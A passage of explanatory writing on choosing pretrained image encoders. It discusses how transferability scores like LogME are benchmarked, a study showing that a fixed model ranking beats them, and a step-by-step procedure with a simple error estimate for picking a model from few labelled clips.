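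### Predicting without fine-tuning

Transferability scores are designed for that situation. They use the labels the user has to compare encoders without fine-tuning every candidate. A program runs the new images through each frozen encoder and calculates how well the features fit the labels. LogME, for instance, estimates how probable the labels are given the features. The user then fine-tunes only the encoder with the highest score.

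*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how researchers usually test these scores. The test suite has 11 convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet, seven of which are ResNets or DenseNets of different sizes. Researchers fine-tune all 11 on each dataset and check whether the scores predict the resulting ranking. They measure the agreement with a weighted tau, which counts pairs that include a top model more heavily.

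Singh and colleagues compared six transferability scores with a fixed ranking of networks that ignores the dataset. The fixed ranking mostly alternates ResNets and DenseNets from largest to smallest and puts small networks for mobile phones last. Over six datasets, it had an average weighted tau of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the transferability scores.

The list probably benefits from hindsight, since its makers could see how the networks ranked on these datasets. A stricter test would be to build the list from some datasets and try it on others, as Fang and colleagues did when they used five practical datasets to predict the order on a sixth. But ResNet-152 came first on eight of the ten datasets in the suite, so almost any sensible list would put it near the top. That result is further evidence that one order can hold across many datasets when the networks learned from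 the same images and labels and differ mainly in size.

A suite like that can't show whether a score can be used to identify the networks that suit a particular dataset. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger networks from each family, leaving one, every transferability score fell below 0.6 on all the datasets except textures and pets. The size of the gap between two networks' scores didn't reliably indicate the size of the gap in their accuracy either. On the pets dataset, a LogME gap of 0.09 could mean an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

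Any new method for choosing a model should have to beat a fixed list of models when tested on models of similar size from different families.

### Choosing a model for a new domain with few labels

Suppose that someone has 300 labelled clips from a new domain and wants to choose one encoder. The evidence suggests the following procedure:

1. **Describe the use.** Write down what the model must output, how many labels are available for training, and whether the encoder will stay frozen. Note which mistakes would be most costly.
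2. **Choose a default.** Find the published comparison closest to this use in adaptation, number of labels and kind of image, and take its winner. If nothing is close, take the winner on an average over many varied datasets.
3. **Add a few different challengers.** Three or four models from other families, with other pre-training goals, are more useful than more sizes of the default.
4. **Split the clips by source.** Keep all the clips from one video, patient or camera on the same side of the split between training and test data. In a pilot for SHELF, an ordinary random split put versions of the same writing brief on both sides for 598 of 600 briefs, which can make a model look better than it is.
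5. **Adapt every candidate as in the final use.** Train on four-fifths of the clips, test on the rest, and rotate until every clip has served once as a test. Give each candidate the same small search over training settings, using only the training clips.
6. **Switch only for a clear lead.** Decide beforehand how large a lead a challenger needs, and check the costly mistakes separately.

For the last step, the user can estimate the standard error of the gap between two models' accuracies as roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of test clips and d is the share of clips that exactly one model gets right. With 300 clips and d = 20%, this is 2.6 points, so a lead of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. The margin is wider if many clips come from the same few videos, or if the user compares several challengers and looks only at the best one. A pilot of this size can't separate close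 competitors, but it would probably detect gaps like the 11 to 17 points by which CtP led on gymnastic leaps and trailed GDT with 1,000 clips of UCF-101. If no challenger has a clear lead, the user can keep the default or choose the model that is cheapest to run.
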